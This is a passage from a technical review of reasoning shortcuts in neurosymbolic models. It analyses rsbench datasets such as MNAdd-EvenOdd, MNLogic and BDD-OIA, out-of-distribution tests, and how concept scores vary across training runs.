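*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) extends this dataset in steps, on the expectation that more sums will improve digit accuracy. One version adds 0 + 2 = 2, and three others also add 0 + 3 = 3, 0 + 4 = 4 or both. But if a single network reads each image separately, 0 + 2 = 2 is enough to rule out every wrong mapping, because it forces the network to read 2 correctly and the original sums then determine 3 and 4. Any improvement from the other added sums must therefore come from easier training.

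MNAdd-EvenOdd uses all ten digits but only 16 of the 100 ordered pairs in training. They come from eight sums:

| Even digits | Odd digits |
|---|---|
| 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

Every pair in the left column combines 0, 2 or 4 with 6 or 8. If a network reads 0, 2 and 4 as t higher than they are, and 6 and 8 as t lower, the two errors cancel in every sum. The same happens in the right column if the network reads 1 and 3 as s higher and 5, 7 and 9 as s lower.

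If t is odd, the network reads every even digit as an odd one, and if s is odd, it reads every odd digit as an even one. The sums don't give this away, because two odd digits add up to an even number just as two even digits do. With t = s = 5, the exchange is complete:

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read as | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

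The network now computes 0 + 6 as 5 + 1 and 3 + 9 as 8 + 4. It gets every training sum right even though it misidentifies every digit. Its concept collapse is 0 because it still uses all ten digits.

Both t and s can be any whole number from 0 to 5, since any other value would require a reading below 0 or above 9. That gives 36 mappings, 35 of them wrong, which matches the count Takemura and colleagues got from their solver. The *rsbench* website gives 49 shortcuts, which doesn't match the count from these eight sums.

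Adding the single pair 0 + 1 to the training data would rule out all 35 wrong solutions. A network that reads 0 as t and 1 as 1 + s would compute the sum as t + (1 + s), which equals 1 only if t and s are both 0. But the designers left out every pair that combines an even digit with an odd one. Those 50 pairs, along with 34 others, occur only in the out-of-distribution test.

### Equations and logic formulas

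MNMath extends addition of handwritten digits to systems of equations. The input is a row of handwritten digits, and the label gives the result of each equation. The typical shortcut is to swap 3 and 4, which leaves the labels correct if the two digits occur only together, in equations such as 3 + 4 = 7 and 3 × 4 = 12.

In MNLogic, the images show only 0s and 1s, which stand for the truth values of the variables in a logic formula. The label is whether the formula is true. By default, the formula is an XOR of all the bits, and the typical shortcut is to flip some of them.

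If one network reads every bit in an XOR task, it can flip either all of them or none. Only an even number of flips leaves the XOR unchanged. When the training data contains all combinations, a two-bit or four-bit task therefore has a shortcut for such a network. A three-bit task has none, so it can't test whether the network would take one.

The MNLogic generator also produces random formulas. The user sets the number of bits, the number of clauses and their length, and the generator avoids clauses that are always true or always false. Researchers can then check whether a result holds for many formulas or only for XOR.

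### Shapes and colours

Kand-Logic is based on Kandinsky patterns, which are artificial images of simple geometric shapes. Each shape is a square, triangle or circle, and is red, blue or yellow. The model must decide whether the images in an input fit the same pattern, such as "all shapes have the same colour" or "exactly two have the same shape". In a typical shortcut, the model confuses shape with colour when either one is enough to get the right answer.

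These patterns only compare objects with each other, which creates another ambiguity. A model can consistently call red shapes blue and blue shapes red, and two shapes of the same colour will still match. There are six ways to assign the three colour names and six for the three shape names, so 36 combinations fit the labels and only one is right. More images would not resolve this ambiguity, whereas adding one more digit pair was enough for MNAdd-EvenOdd.

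CLE4EVR uses rendered 3D scenes, with ten shapes, ten colours, two materials and three sizes. According to the website, an image is positive by default if at least two objects have the same shape and colour. A model that mistakes red pyramids for grey spheres would still count two red pyramids as a match. Xu analysed a version of the rule that also requires the same material, so papers that use CLE4EVR need to state which rule they mean.

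Users can set the number of objects per scene, change the rule and decide whether objects may hide one another. But the formula for counting shortcuts doesn't cover scenes with completely hidden objects.

### Real and rendered traffic

BDD-OIA is the only dataset in the suite made of real photographs. It comes from earlier work on autonomous driving, and its labels record which of four actions are safe: driving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. In simplified form, the main rules are:

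- A green light, traffic to follow or a clear road allows the car to go forward.
- A red light, a stop sign or an obstacle means that it must stop.
- If it must stop, it can't go forward.

When a rule requires stopping for pedestrians or red lights, a model can confuse the two and still correctly predict that the car should stop. Traffic rules need to list several reasons for stopping, so nobody had to invent this ambiguity for a benchmark.

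With photographs, however, researchers cannot control which concept combinations appear in the data. The 16,082 training images can cover at most 0.8% of all concept combinations. Some of the missing combinations are impossible, and others are just rare. A researcher who wants more images with a pedestrian and no red light has to find them.

Many experiments also don't start from the photographs. The data archive for *A Benchmark Suite for Systematically Evaluating Reasoning Shortcuts* includes a preprocessed version that represents each image as 2,048 numbers, computed by an object detector already trained to find objects in road scenes. Perception is easier for a model that uses these features than for one that starts from pixels, so its concept errors are less likely to come from poor perception. They are also weaker evidence of how a network trained from scratch would behave.

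SDD-OIA replaces the photographs with scenes rendered in Blender, a 3D graphics program. It has the same 21 concepts, four actions and, by default, rules, so it allows similar shortcuts. Its images are 469 by 387 pixels, compared with 1280 by 720. It also has 1,000 out-of-distribution images for which the rules include an exception for emergencies.

### How the generators work

To make a new dataset, a user edits a configuration file and runs the generator. For the digit and Kandinsky tasks, the file can specify how many digits or images each input contains and which formula or pattern determines the label. For the 3D tasks, it also describes the scenes. Because the generator creates the contents of each image, it can also produce the concept annotations automatically and without mistakes.

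The user can keep some combinations out of training and reserve them for the out-of-distribution test. MNAdd-EvenOdd is split this way, with sizes that correspond to 420 training, 120 validation and 60 test examples for each of the 16 chosen pairs, and 60 out-of-distribution examples for each of the other 84. Before generating any images, the user can run *countrss*, the suite's counting program, to check whether the chosen split allows shortcuts. The program can also work with a random fraction of the combinations, such as a quarter.

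The SDD-OIA generator first picks a label, then picks a set of concepts that leads to it, and then renders a scene with those concepts. This gives direct control over how common each action label is, but the sampling order can affect which concepts a model learns well.

Marconato and colleagues describe the effect with a task in which the label is the larger of two digits. If all ten labels are equally common, 0 is easier to learn than 9, because the label 0 occurs only when both digits are 0 and so identifies both of them. But if the generator picks the digits at random and then computes the label, 9 is easier to learn, because 19% of the labels are 9 and only 1% are 0.

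Someone comparing two generated datasets could therefore mistake an effect of the sampling for an effect of the shortcuts. It would help if papers reported how often each concept occurs, as well as which combinations occur.

### The code and newer tasks

The *rsbench* code is openly available, mostly under a BSD licence, and includes the generators, data loaders, example models, metrics and a tutorial. The data archive (version 1, June 2024) contains Kand-Logic, BDD-OIA and SDD-OIA, along with precomputed image features, but has no separate folders for the digit tasks or CLE4EVR. Most of the data can be reused with attribution, but Kand-Logic is under the stricter GPL, like the code it builds on.

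The original tasks remain in use. *Right for the Right Reasons* tests its method on MNAdd-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic and BDD-OIA, and *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* used the even-or-odd task in September 2026.

In 2025, Bortolotti and colleagues used the odd-or-even sum task to study models that learn the rules together with the concepts. The training data contain even-even, odd-odd and odd-even pairs of digits, while even-odd pairs appear only in the out-of-distribution test. A model with a fixed rule will still label the even-odd pairs correctly if it confuses digits only with others of the same parity. A model with a learned rule may fail, because its training didn't determine how its label layer should treat these pairs.

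*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets* also includes a text task built on restaurant reviews. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, researchers have used a small game in which the player must collect a pickaxe and a gem, in either order, before going to a door. Because the order doesn't matter, the network can swap the concepts "pickaxe" and "gem" and still earn every reward.

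Datasets with harder images are also becoming available, though not always to expose wrong concepts. *Accelerating NeurASP with vectorization and caching* (2026) criticises the usual benchmarks for their simple inputs and small number of concepts, and introduces arithmetic with pictures of playing cards. Harder images don't by themselves create a shortcut. If the cards appear in enough different combinations, the labels may determine every concept, and a low concept score would then point to poor recognition rather than a shortcut.

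Existing tasks also use a narrow range of rules. According to *Moose* (2026), all published results on reasoning shortcuts concern simple true-or-false formulas, the basic database rule language Datalog, or relations among a finite set of objects. None cover OWL, the standard language for web ontologies, which many medical and scientific databases use to define their terms. *Moose* extends the study of shortcuts to one logic in the OWL family.

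### Do results carry over to natural tasks?

Only one of the eight datasets consists of real photographs, and most have few concepts or very uniform images. This uniformity can change which method looks best. *Right for the Right Reasons* compares a method that needs one labelled image per concept value with a baseline that trains on many altered copies of the labelled images. The method is far better on the even-or-odd digits but hardly better on Kand-Logic. According to the paper, instances of a Kand-Logic concept look so similar that altered copies of one image cover most of what the model will see. Handwritten digits vary more, and pedestrians vary more still.

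In their survey, Marconato and colleagues list concept annotations and prototypes (a few labelled examples per concept) as remedies that work on artificial tasks with digits, Kandinsky patterns and CLEVR-type scenes, but not on BDD-OIA. Other remedies are hard to apply to BDD-OIA at all, such as making the model reconstruct its input from its concepts. This is feasible for a digit, but to reconstruct a pedestrian, the model would first have to separate the person from the street, and the photographs alone don't show where one ends and the other begins.

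The digit tasks contain shortcuts by design, so a high failure rate on MNAdd-EvenOdd doesn't indicate how often shortcuts occur elsewhere. A digit dataset collected for another purpose would probably contain a pair like 0 + 1. These tasks are better suited to comparing methods under a known ambiguity.

Some evidence suggests that ambiguous rules are common outside purpose-built benchmarks. Marconato and colleagues report that a 2024 study found an extremely high number of shortcuts in task formulas widely used in reinforcement learning. These shortcuts only renamed concepts and never merged them, so they did no harm while the program learned a single task. They could still cause trouble when the program reused the concepts in other tasks.

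One group of collaborators, centred on the University of Trento, designed most of these tasks and developed much of the theory, so the choice of tasks may favour certain conclusions. Other teams have since trained their own models on the same tasks, which helps check the experiments but doesn't test for this bias. BDD-OIA is partly an exception because its photographs and concept annotations come from a different team, but the annotations have faults.

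A large real dataset with explicit rules would be the obvious next step. Marconato and colleagues suggest ROAD-R, a driving dataset with logical requirements, but the August 2026 version of their survey still describes its use for studying reasoning shortcuts as unexplored.

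## What do out-of-distribution tests add?

An out-of-distribution test can expose bad concepts using only labels, by checking the model's final answers in a situation that training did not cover.

One kind of out-of-distribution test, the new-combination test, keeps the rule but combines concepts in ways that weren't in the training data. For example, a model trained on 2 + 3 and 4 + 5 might have to add 2 and 4. The other kind, the new-rule test, keeps the concepts but changes what follows from them, such as by having a driving model apply the rules for ambulances.

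Both tests work because a shortcut's concept errors cancel out under one rule and on one set of combinations, which is how it gives the right labels. If the rule or the combinations change, the errors may stop cancelling and produce a wrong label. Anyone who knows the right label can detect this without knowing which concepts the model predicted.

Building the test can still take some annotation. To find dashcam photographs with combinations missing from the training set, someone has to know what each photograph contains, whereas generated datasets don't need this annotation.

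### Eight new pairs

The digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 form eight pairs that are missing from the two-sum training set, if order is ignored. The three wrong mappings give these sums:

| New pair | True sum | Mapping A | Mapping B | Mapping C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| 2 + 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 2 + 5 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 + 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 + 4 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 + 5 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 9 |
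| 4 + 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 + 5 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Correct sums | | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

Mapping A gives 8 instead of 6 for the pair (2,4), but it still gives the right sum, 7, for (2,5), because it reads the 2 one too high and the 5 one too low. If the test split contained only (2,5) and (3,4), mapping A would have 100% label accuracy despite misreading every digit. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* states that reasoning shortcuts break out-of-distribution generalisation, but a test split shows this failure only if it contains a combination for which the shortcut changes the label.

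Even accuracy on all eight pairs doesn't rank the mappings by concept quality. A and C both get a quarter of the sums right, although A identifies none of the digits correctly and C identifies half.

Counting the wrong mappings that each test pair exposes can help in choosing the pairs. Of the 59 wrong mappings that fit the training sums, (2,4) exposes 54 and so does (2,5). They miss different mappings, so together they expose all 59. Adding (3,5) to (2,4) exposes no others. If only the intended mapping gives the right label for every training and test pair, a model that labels them all correctly must also identify the digits correctly, provided it reads each image separately and consistently.

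A pair that would remove a shortcut in training can therefore also detect it in testing. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* adds the pair 0 + 2 to the training rules of MNAdd-Half. If that pair were held out for testing instead, it would expose both of the task's shortcuts, which give 3 and 4 rather than 2.

### When only a new rule will do

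In some tasks, testing on new combinations of concepts can't reveal that a model has learned the wrong ones. Pedestrians and red lights are interchangeable under the ordinary driving rule, so a model that confuses them still predicts the right action. Bortolotti and colleagues point out a similar problem when the label is whether the sum of two digits is odd or even, since a model can replace each digit with its remainder after division by 2. Changing the rule to ordinary addition exposes this substitution, because the model then computes 3 + 4 as 1 + 0.

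For driving, Marconato and colleagues use an exception that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the street. The table shows the results of applying this exception to two faulty models. One swaps the red-light and pedestrian concepts. The other predicts a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never predicts a pedestrian.

| Scene during an emergency | Correct action | Model that swaps | Model that merges |
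|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light only | Go | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Go | Go |
| Both | Stop | Stop | Go |

Each model gets two of the four scenes right. The swapping model makes one unnecessary stop and drives towards a pedestrian once, while the merging model drives towards a pedestrian twice. If the test scenes had red lights but no pedestrians, the merging model would get a perfect score.

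### The ambulance test

*rsbench* includes an out-of-distribution test for SDD-OIA, its dataset of rendered traffic scenes. When a new variable, "emergency", is true, the ordinary rules for stopping and turning are replaced by rules that let the vehicle cross red lights. The formula on the project's website makes both sets of rules apply when there is no emergency, so anyone who implements it needs to correct the second condition.

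Label accuracy on such a test can drop even when a model's concepts are good, because it also depends on where the model's rules are stored. In DPL and LTN, researchers can replace the old rules with the new ones without changing the concept extractor. In a CBM or a black-box network, whatever the model learned about the traffic rules is in its weights. If researchers score the model against the new labels without changing those weights, it will be marked wrong when it correctly recognizes a red light and stops, as the rule it learned requires.

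The four emergency scenes above show how much this matters. If they are equally common, models with different concepts and rules label these shares of them correctly:

| Concepts | Rules the model applies | Ordinary labels correct | Emergency labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | New | 100% | 100% |
| Correct | Old | 100% | 75% |
| Swapped | New | 100% | 50% |
| Swapped | Old | 100% | 75% |
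| Merged | New | 100% | 50% |
| Merged | Old | 100% | 75% |

(For the ordinary labels, every model applies the ordinary rule.)

A model that keeps the old rules makes errors only when there is a red light and no pedestrian. This is true whether its concepts are correct, swapped or merged, so the test can't be used to tell which they are. With the new rules, the accuracy of a model with swapped concepts drops by 50 points instead of 25, although its concepts are no worse.

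The drop also depends on a model's in-distribution accuracy. A model that guessed at random on both tests would have no drop. The size of the drop is therefore a poor way to rank models by concept quality, especially if some have fixed rules and others have learned rules.

Researchers in other fields have similar doubts about out-of-distribution tests. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that these tests capture a model's possible failures in real use. It compares the test results of question-answering models with specific failures documented in earlier work.

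### Finding the cause of a drop

A drop in out-of-distribution accuracy can come from wrong concepts, from harder images or from a label layer that can't apply the new rule. The most useful control is to change the images and the rule one at a time. On SDD-OIA this would need no new annotations, because the generator records the concepts in every scene and the correct label under either rule follows from those concepts.

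| | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | Usual score | Drop from the concepts or the label layer |
| New images | Drop from unfamiliar scenes or combinations | All causes together |

To find out whether a CBM's concepts or its learned label layer caused the errors, researchers can use a program to apply the emergency rule to the concepts the CBM predicts on the ordinary images. If the labels are then right, the label layer was at fault. DPL already applies the rules this way, so a drop in its label accuracy on familiar images would suggest that its concepts are at fault.

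A black-box network has no concept outputs to pass to a program. Researchers could instead retrain only its last layer on some emergency examples. If its performance recovered, its internal activations already contained the information it needed, though not necessarily as the named concepts.

A model may fail on new images under the ordinary rule either because they are hard to recognise or because their new combinations of concepts expose a shortcut. An extractor trained with full concept annotations is a useful reference here too, because any drop in its performance on the same images roughly measures how hard they are.

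The comparison needs fewer labels for digits. With one labelled image per digit, *Right for the Right Reasons* raised DPL's concept F1 on even-or-odd addition from 0.04 to 0.96. Testing DPL trained with and without those labels on the same unseen digit pairs would show how many of the wrong sums came from misread digits.

### Digits and sums on unseen pairs

Some newer experiments report both concept accuracy and out-of-distribution label accuracy. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) contains the most informative ones. It introduces NeSyDM, a predictor that fills in its concepts step by step, so that its reading of one digit can depend on its reading of the other. The training objective includes a term that encourages NeSyDM to spread its probability over several readings. One version of this term covers all readings, and the other covers only those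 that fit the label.

These are the average accuracies on MNAdd-Half over ten runs, in per cent:

| Model | Sums, familiar pairs | Digits, familiar pairs | Sums, new pairs | Digits, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 98.2 | 42.8 | 5.8 | 39.0 |
| SL | 99.6 | 42.9 | 0.5 | 38.9 |
| BEARS with DPL | 99.2 | 43.3 | 6.3 | 39.5 |
| NeSyDM, all readings | 99.1 | 79.4 | 10.9 | 57.2 |
| NeSyDM, fitting readings | 99.1 | 71.2 | 28.3 | 61.8 |

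The two known shortcuts explain the DPL figures almost exactly. A model using either one would classify 0 and 1 correctly and misclassify 2, 3 and 4, giving a digit accuracy of 6/14, or 42.9%, on the familiar pairs. On the 18 new pairs, it would get 14 of 36 digits right (38.9%) and only one sum right, 1 + 1 (5.6%).

SL classifies the digits as accurately as DPL but gets almost none of the new sums right. This difference probably comes from the label layer, because SL takes its label directly from the network instead of applying the rules. The training sums are 0, 1, 5 and 6, so the network never learned to output 2 and would get 1 + 1 wrong even after classifying both digits correctly.

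Of the two versions of NeSyDM, the one that reads digits more accurately on familiar pairs (79.4% against 71.2%) gets fewer of the new sums right (10.9% against 28.3%). The other version also reads the digits in the new pairs slightly better, so concepts are worth scoring on the out-of-distribution images too when annotations exist.

On even-or-odd addition, concept accuracy and new sums disagree more sharply:

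| Model | Sums, familiar pairs | Digits, familiar pairs | Sums, new pairs | Digits, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 70.8 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| SL | 97.4 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 7.1 |
| NeSyDM, fitting readings | 98.3 | 20.3 | 0.02 | 14.3 |

NeSyDM identifies digits by far the most accurately but gets almost none of the new sums right, whereas DPL gets 7.3% of them right. DPL didn't fit even the familiar sums well, so some of its correct answers may be lucky. NeSyDM chooses its label by sampling several digit pairs, adding up each pair and taking the most common sum. That sum can be wrong even if some of the sampled pairs are right. Van Krieken and colleagues found that other ways of choosing the label from the samples may improve NeSyDM's out-of-distribution results.

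Two of this task's known shortcuts show that such a reversal can happen without imperfect training or voting. One swaps every even digit with an odd digit (0 with 5, 1 with 6 and so on). Its errors cancel whenever a pair has one digit from 0 to 4 and one from 5 to 9. 34 of the 84 new pairs fit this pattern, so its out-of-distribution label accuracy is 40%.

A model with the other shortcut reads all the even digits correctly, but reads 1 and 3 as one higher and 5, 7 and 9 as one lower. It gets the 17 new pairs of even digits right, along with 1 + 7 and 3 + 5 in either order, for a total of 21 of 84, or 25%. The model that misreads every digit would therefore score higher on the new sums than this one, which reads half the digits correctly.

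## How much do concept scores differ between training runs?

Most published concept scores are averages over several runs. Each run uses a different random seed, a number that sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. Two runs that differ only in their seed can reach the same label accuracy even when one gets every concept right and the other gets every concept wrong.

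### Why runs end up with different concepts

The two-sum example shows how this happens. When a network could learn to read a 2 and a 3 either correctly or as 4 and 1, the outcome depends on p and q, its starting probabilities of reading the 2 and the 3 correctly. The slopes given earlier imply that training ends at the correct digits if p + q starts above 1, and at the wrong ones if it starts below 1. With q starting at 0.50, a run that starts at p = 0.51 will finish with 100% digit accuracy, and one that starts at p = 0.49 will finish with 0%. When p + q starts this close to 1, the order of the examples can also decide the outcome.

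Larger networks have many more possible solutions. According to *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, a model that predicts each concept independently has disconnected sets of best solutions, and the random starting weights determine which set training reaches.

The possible outcomes aren't always equally likely, though. In Marconato and colleagues' ten runs on the MNIST-AddMul products, the semantic loss averaged a concept F1 of 76%, with a standard deviation of 11.7 points. DPL averaged 37.6% with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points, so its scores were much lower but nearly identical across runs.

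Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, measured how much label accuracy and concept calibration varied over 20 training runs. Each input was a handwritten digit from 0 to 5, and the label gave only the digit's group: {0}, {1, 2} or {3, 4, 5}. Label accuracy was 99.6%, with a deviation of 0.1 percentage points. For the five digits that share a group, the calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) averaged 0.59. Its deviation was 0.11, roughly a hundred times that of label accuracy.

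An average of 0.59 is about what arbitrary choices would produce. A fully confident model that picks a digit from the right group without evidence is correct on about 40% of these images, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is about 0.6. If each run made a separate arbitrary choice for each of the five digits, the deviation across runs would be about 0.22. The reported deviation is lower, which suggests that many runs assign the same digit to every image in a group. Such a run always gets one digit right in each group, so its accuracy is about 40% whichever digits it picks. Runs with equal scores may therefore have learned different concepts.

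### Shortcuts and failures to learn

A low concept score can also mean that the model hasn't learned the task, which doesn't count as a reasoning shortcut. The ontology-prior paper has two models on MNIST addition whose concept scores are almost the same for different reasons. SPL is a framework that, like DPL, computes label probabilities exactly from the rules. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs:

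| Model | Label accuracy (%) | Concept F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPL | 52.6 ± 12.4 | 21.5 ± 11.0 |
| SPL | 98.5 ± 0.5 | 21.3 ± 7.6 |

SPL has learned a shortcut and has little left to gain from the labels. DPL gets almost half of the sums wrong, so its digit errors may come from poor training, and better settings or longer training could help. This version of DPL had a separate yes-or-no output for each digit value instead of one choice among ten, which may have made the task harder.

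An average concept score can combine runs that took a shortcut with runs that failed to learn the labels. In the benchmark suite by Bortolotti and colleagues, a black-box network had an average label F1 of 0.57 on even-or-odd addition, with a deviation of 0.38 over ten runs. Scores between 0 and 1 can vary this much only if some runs learned the labels well and others hardly learned them. The network's average concept F1 of 0.07 includes both groups, so it is a poor guide to how often the network takes a shortcut.

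Some frameworks probably have more failed runs than others. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues say that LTN and abductive learning tend to be more prone to local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves, even though better ones exist.

Poor label predictions don't rule out a shortcut either. In their 2023 paper on reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues added an image-reconstruction penalty to DPL. DPL's label F1 on even-or-odd addition fell from 85.1% to 79.8%, and its concept F1 stayed at 0.1%. They concluded that the penalty had interfered with training and that the model had found an imperfect version of a shortcut. One option is to train for longer. If label F1 improves and concept F1 doesn't, the model was probably learning a shortcut.

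### Thirty runs that fit the labels

In an experiment from the same 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues excluded failed runs before counting shortcuts. They trained DPL, SL and LTN from different seeds until they had 30 models of each kind with a likelihood of at least 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit, then calculated what share of these models had learned a shortcut. The two tasks were the XOR of three bits and full MNIST addition, and the training data contained every combination of bits or digits.

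| Task | How the network reads the input | DPL | SL | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | All bits together | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MNIST addition | Both images together | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| XOR | One shared reader for each bit | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST addition | One shared reader for each digit | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 96.7% figure corresponds to 29 of 30 runs. The 82.9% figure for SL doesn't match any whole number of runs out of 30, but it does match 29 of 35, so the SL result may come from a slightly larger set of runs.

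When the network read both images together, one DPL run and about one in six SL runs found the right digits. Picking at random among all the mappings that fit the sums would almost never find them, so training must favour the intended mapping over most of the others, though far too weakly to rely on.

The zeros in the last two rows are more reliable than 30 runs alone would make them, because with a shared reader, provably only one mapping fits each task. Without that proof, zero shortcuts in 30 runs would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true shortcut rate of up to about 10%.

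These percentages apply only to runs that reached the threshold. Suppose one framework needs 31 attempts to produce 30 good fits and another needs 300. Both could have the same share of shortcuts, but a developer who trains the second once will probably get a model that doesn't work. It is therefore useful to report the number of discarded runs next to the share.

The fixed threshold of 0.95 also suits clean, artificial tasks better than real photographs. The ontology-prior paper uses a version of BDD-OIA with six concepts and a choice between stopping and going forward. Even a model trained with full concept annotations got only 77.0% of the labels right on this dataset. The models trained without them got between 76.5% and 76.8%, so they had learned the labels about as well as could be expected. On data like this, the annotated model's label accuracy is a more sensible threshold.

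A shared reader removes the shortcuts from full addition, but not from tasks with missing combinations. All the models in the 2023 paper's even-or-odd experiment used a shared reader. Without further help, DPL, SL and LTN had average concept F1 scores of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%, each with a deviation of 0.1 points over ten runs, so the scores were close to zero in every run.

### Five runs with an average of one half

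In other cases, an average doesn't show what the individual runs learned. Bortolotti and colleagues trained DPL on the XOR of four handwritten bits, a task from MNLogic. Over five runs, DPL averaged 0.99 label accuracy and 0.51 concept accuracy, with a deviation of 0.06 for the concepts.

Each bit had its own reader, so the network could invert some bits and leave others alone. Since only an even number of inversions preserves the XOR, a run that fits the labels must invert none of the bits, two of them or all four, provided the training data cover all 16 combinations. Its concept accuracy is then 1, 0.5 or 0. An average of 0.5 could come from very different sets of runs:

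| Perfect runs | Half-inverted runs | Fully inverted runs | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

None of the models in the first set has perfect concepts. Two in the last set do, but a developer would need a way to identify them.

The reported standard deviation shows that no DPL run was perfect or fully inverted. Among n runs, no single run can lie more than √(n − 1) standard deviations from the mean. For five runs the limit is two standard deviations, so every DPL run must have scored between about 0.39 and 0.63.

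Bortolotti and colleagues interpret the 50% as a sign that the models have no inherent preference between the correct solution and the shortcut. The small deviation rules out a mix of runs that found the correct solution and runs that found the shortcut. The network could still have no preference among the solutions. Six of the eight solutions invert two of the four bits, one inverts none and one inverts all four. If all eight were equally likely, the chance that five runs would each invert two bits would be (6/8)⁵, or about 24%.

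Even a deviation of 0.06 is larger than expected. If the readers consistently copied or inverted their bits and gave 99% correct labels, every half-inverted run would score within about 0.01 of 0.5. The training data may have lacked some bit combinations, which could allow other solutions, or the readers may not have been completely separate.

Label scores need the same scrutiny. On the same task, a CBM had a label accuracy of 0.95 with a deviation of 0.10. Four perfect runs and one at 0.75 would give exactly these figures. If that is what happened, the run at 0.75 failed to learn the task, and its concept score belongs in a separate group.

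### Counting near-correct runs

A more direct approach is to count how many runs get the concepts nearly right. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* does this for MNIST addition, using ten runs per method and a concept F1 threshold of 0.85. It also groups the runs by the concept mappings they learned.

The paper's own method adds background knowledge to training as soft rules, which make some concept vectors less probable without forbidding them. For addition, the rules include information about the order of the two digits, which the sum doesn't provide. HardPC, one of the baselines, treats the rules as strict. BEARS uses only one concept extractor here.

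The paper scores the concepts in two ways. The raw score uses the concept extractor's output. The structured score uses the most probable digits given the predicted sum and the rules. The count of near-correct runs uses the structured score.

| Method | Raw concept F1 | Structured concept F1 | Near-correct runs | Groups of mappings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPL | 0.215 ± 0.110 | 0.222 ± 0.108 | 0 of 10 | 3 |
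| SPL | 0.213 ± 0.076 | 0.208 ± 0.081 | 0 of 10 | 2 |
| HardPC | 0.267 ± 0.070 | 0.257 ± 0.074 | 0 of 10 | 2 |
| BEARS, one extractor | 0.215 ± 0.112 | 0.210 ± 0.122 | 0 of 10 | 2 |
| Soft rules | 0.498 ± 0.089 | 0.915 ± 0.199 | 9 of 10 | 2 |

The count is easier to interpret than the average of 0.915. Nine runs at 0.98 and one at about 0.33 would give almost exactly that mean and standard deviation, so probably no run scored near 0.915. A single training run has a good chance of producing very good concepts and a small chance of producing very poor ones.

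But the result depends on the structured score. With ten runs, no run can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so no raw score can have been above about 0.77. If the count used raw scores, it would be 0 of 10 for this method as well. According to the paper, the extractor alone doesn't fully recover the concepts, which matters for anyone who wants to reuse it in a task without the sum and the ordering rules.

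The baselines' zeros can't all be interpreted the same way either, because DPL failed to learn the sums in this experiment, whereas the other three baselines got at least 98% of them right. DPL's three groups may include half-trained models as well as distinct shortcuts.

The number of groups is harder to use than the number of near-correct runs. The paper finds the groups with k-means, an algorithm that sorts similar items into a chosen number of clusters, and chooses that number with the silhouette score, a measure of how well separated the clusters are. Because this score is defined only for two or more clusters, a method whose ten runs all learned the same mapping would still get a 2 unless the code handles a single cluster separately. Similar mappings can also end up in one group, so the number of groups isn't a count of different mappings. SPL has as few groups as the soft-rules method,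 although none of SPL's runs came close to the right digits.

### Reporting the runs

The simplest improvement would be to publish the score of every run. Ten scores fit on one line, and readers could then see which runs failed and which took a shortcut, instead of often having to guess. In the 2023 experiments, DPL with both a reconstruction penalty and some concept annotations averaged a concept F1 of 1.9% on even-or-odd addition, with a deviation of 4.4 points. An F1 score can't be negative, so a deviation this large means at least one run did much better than the rest. For example, nine runs at 0.5% and one at 14.5% would produce about the same mean and deviation.

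Papers should report each run's concept score with its label score so that readers can tell shortcuts from failures to learn. For example, Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf report that NeSyDM failed outright on 2 of 20 seeds in an XOR task, which an average over all 20 would have hidden.

Counting shortcuts in only a few runs gives an imprecise estimate of how often they occur. If none appear in 5 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, and if none appear in 10 runs, it could be as high as 26%. Papers also need to define what they count as a run. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf's deviations for BEARS come from four ensembles of five models each, while their deviations for single models come from 20 separate models. Averaging within an ensemble removes some of the variation, so the two kinds of deviation aren't directly comparable.

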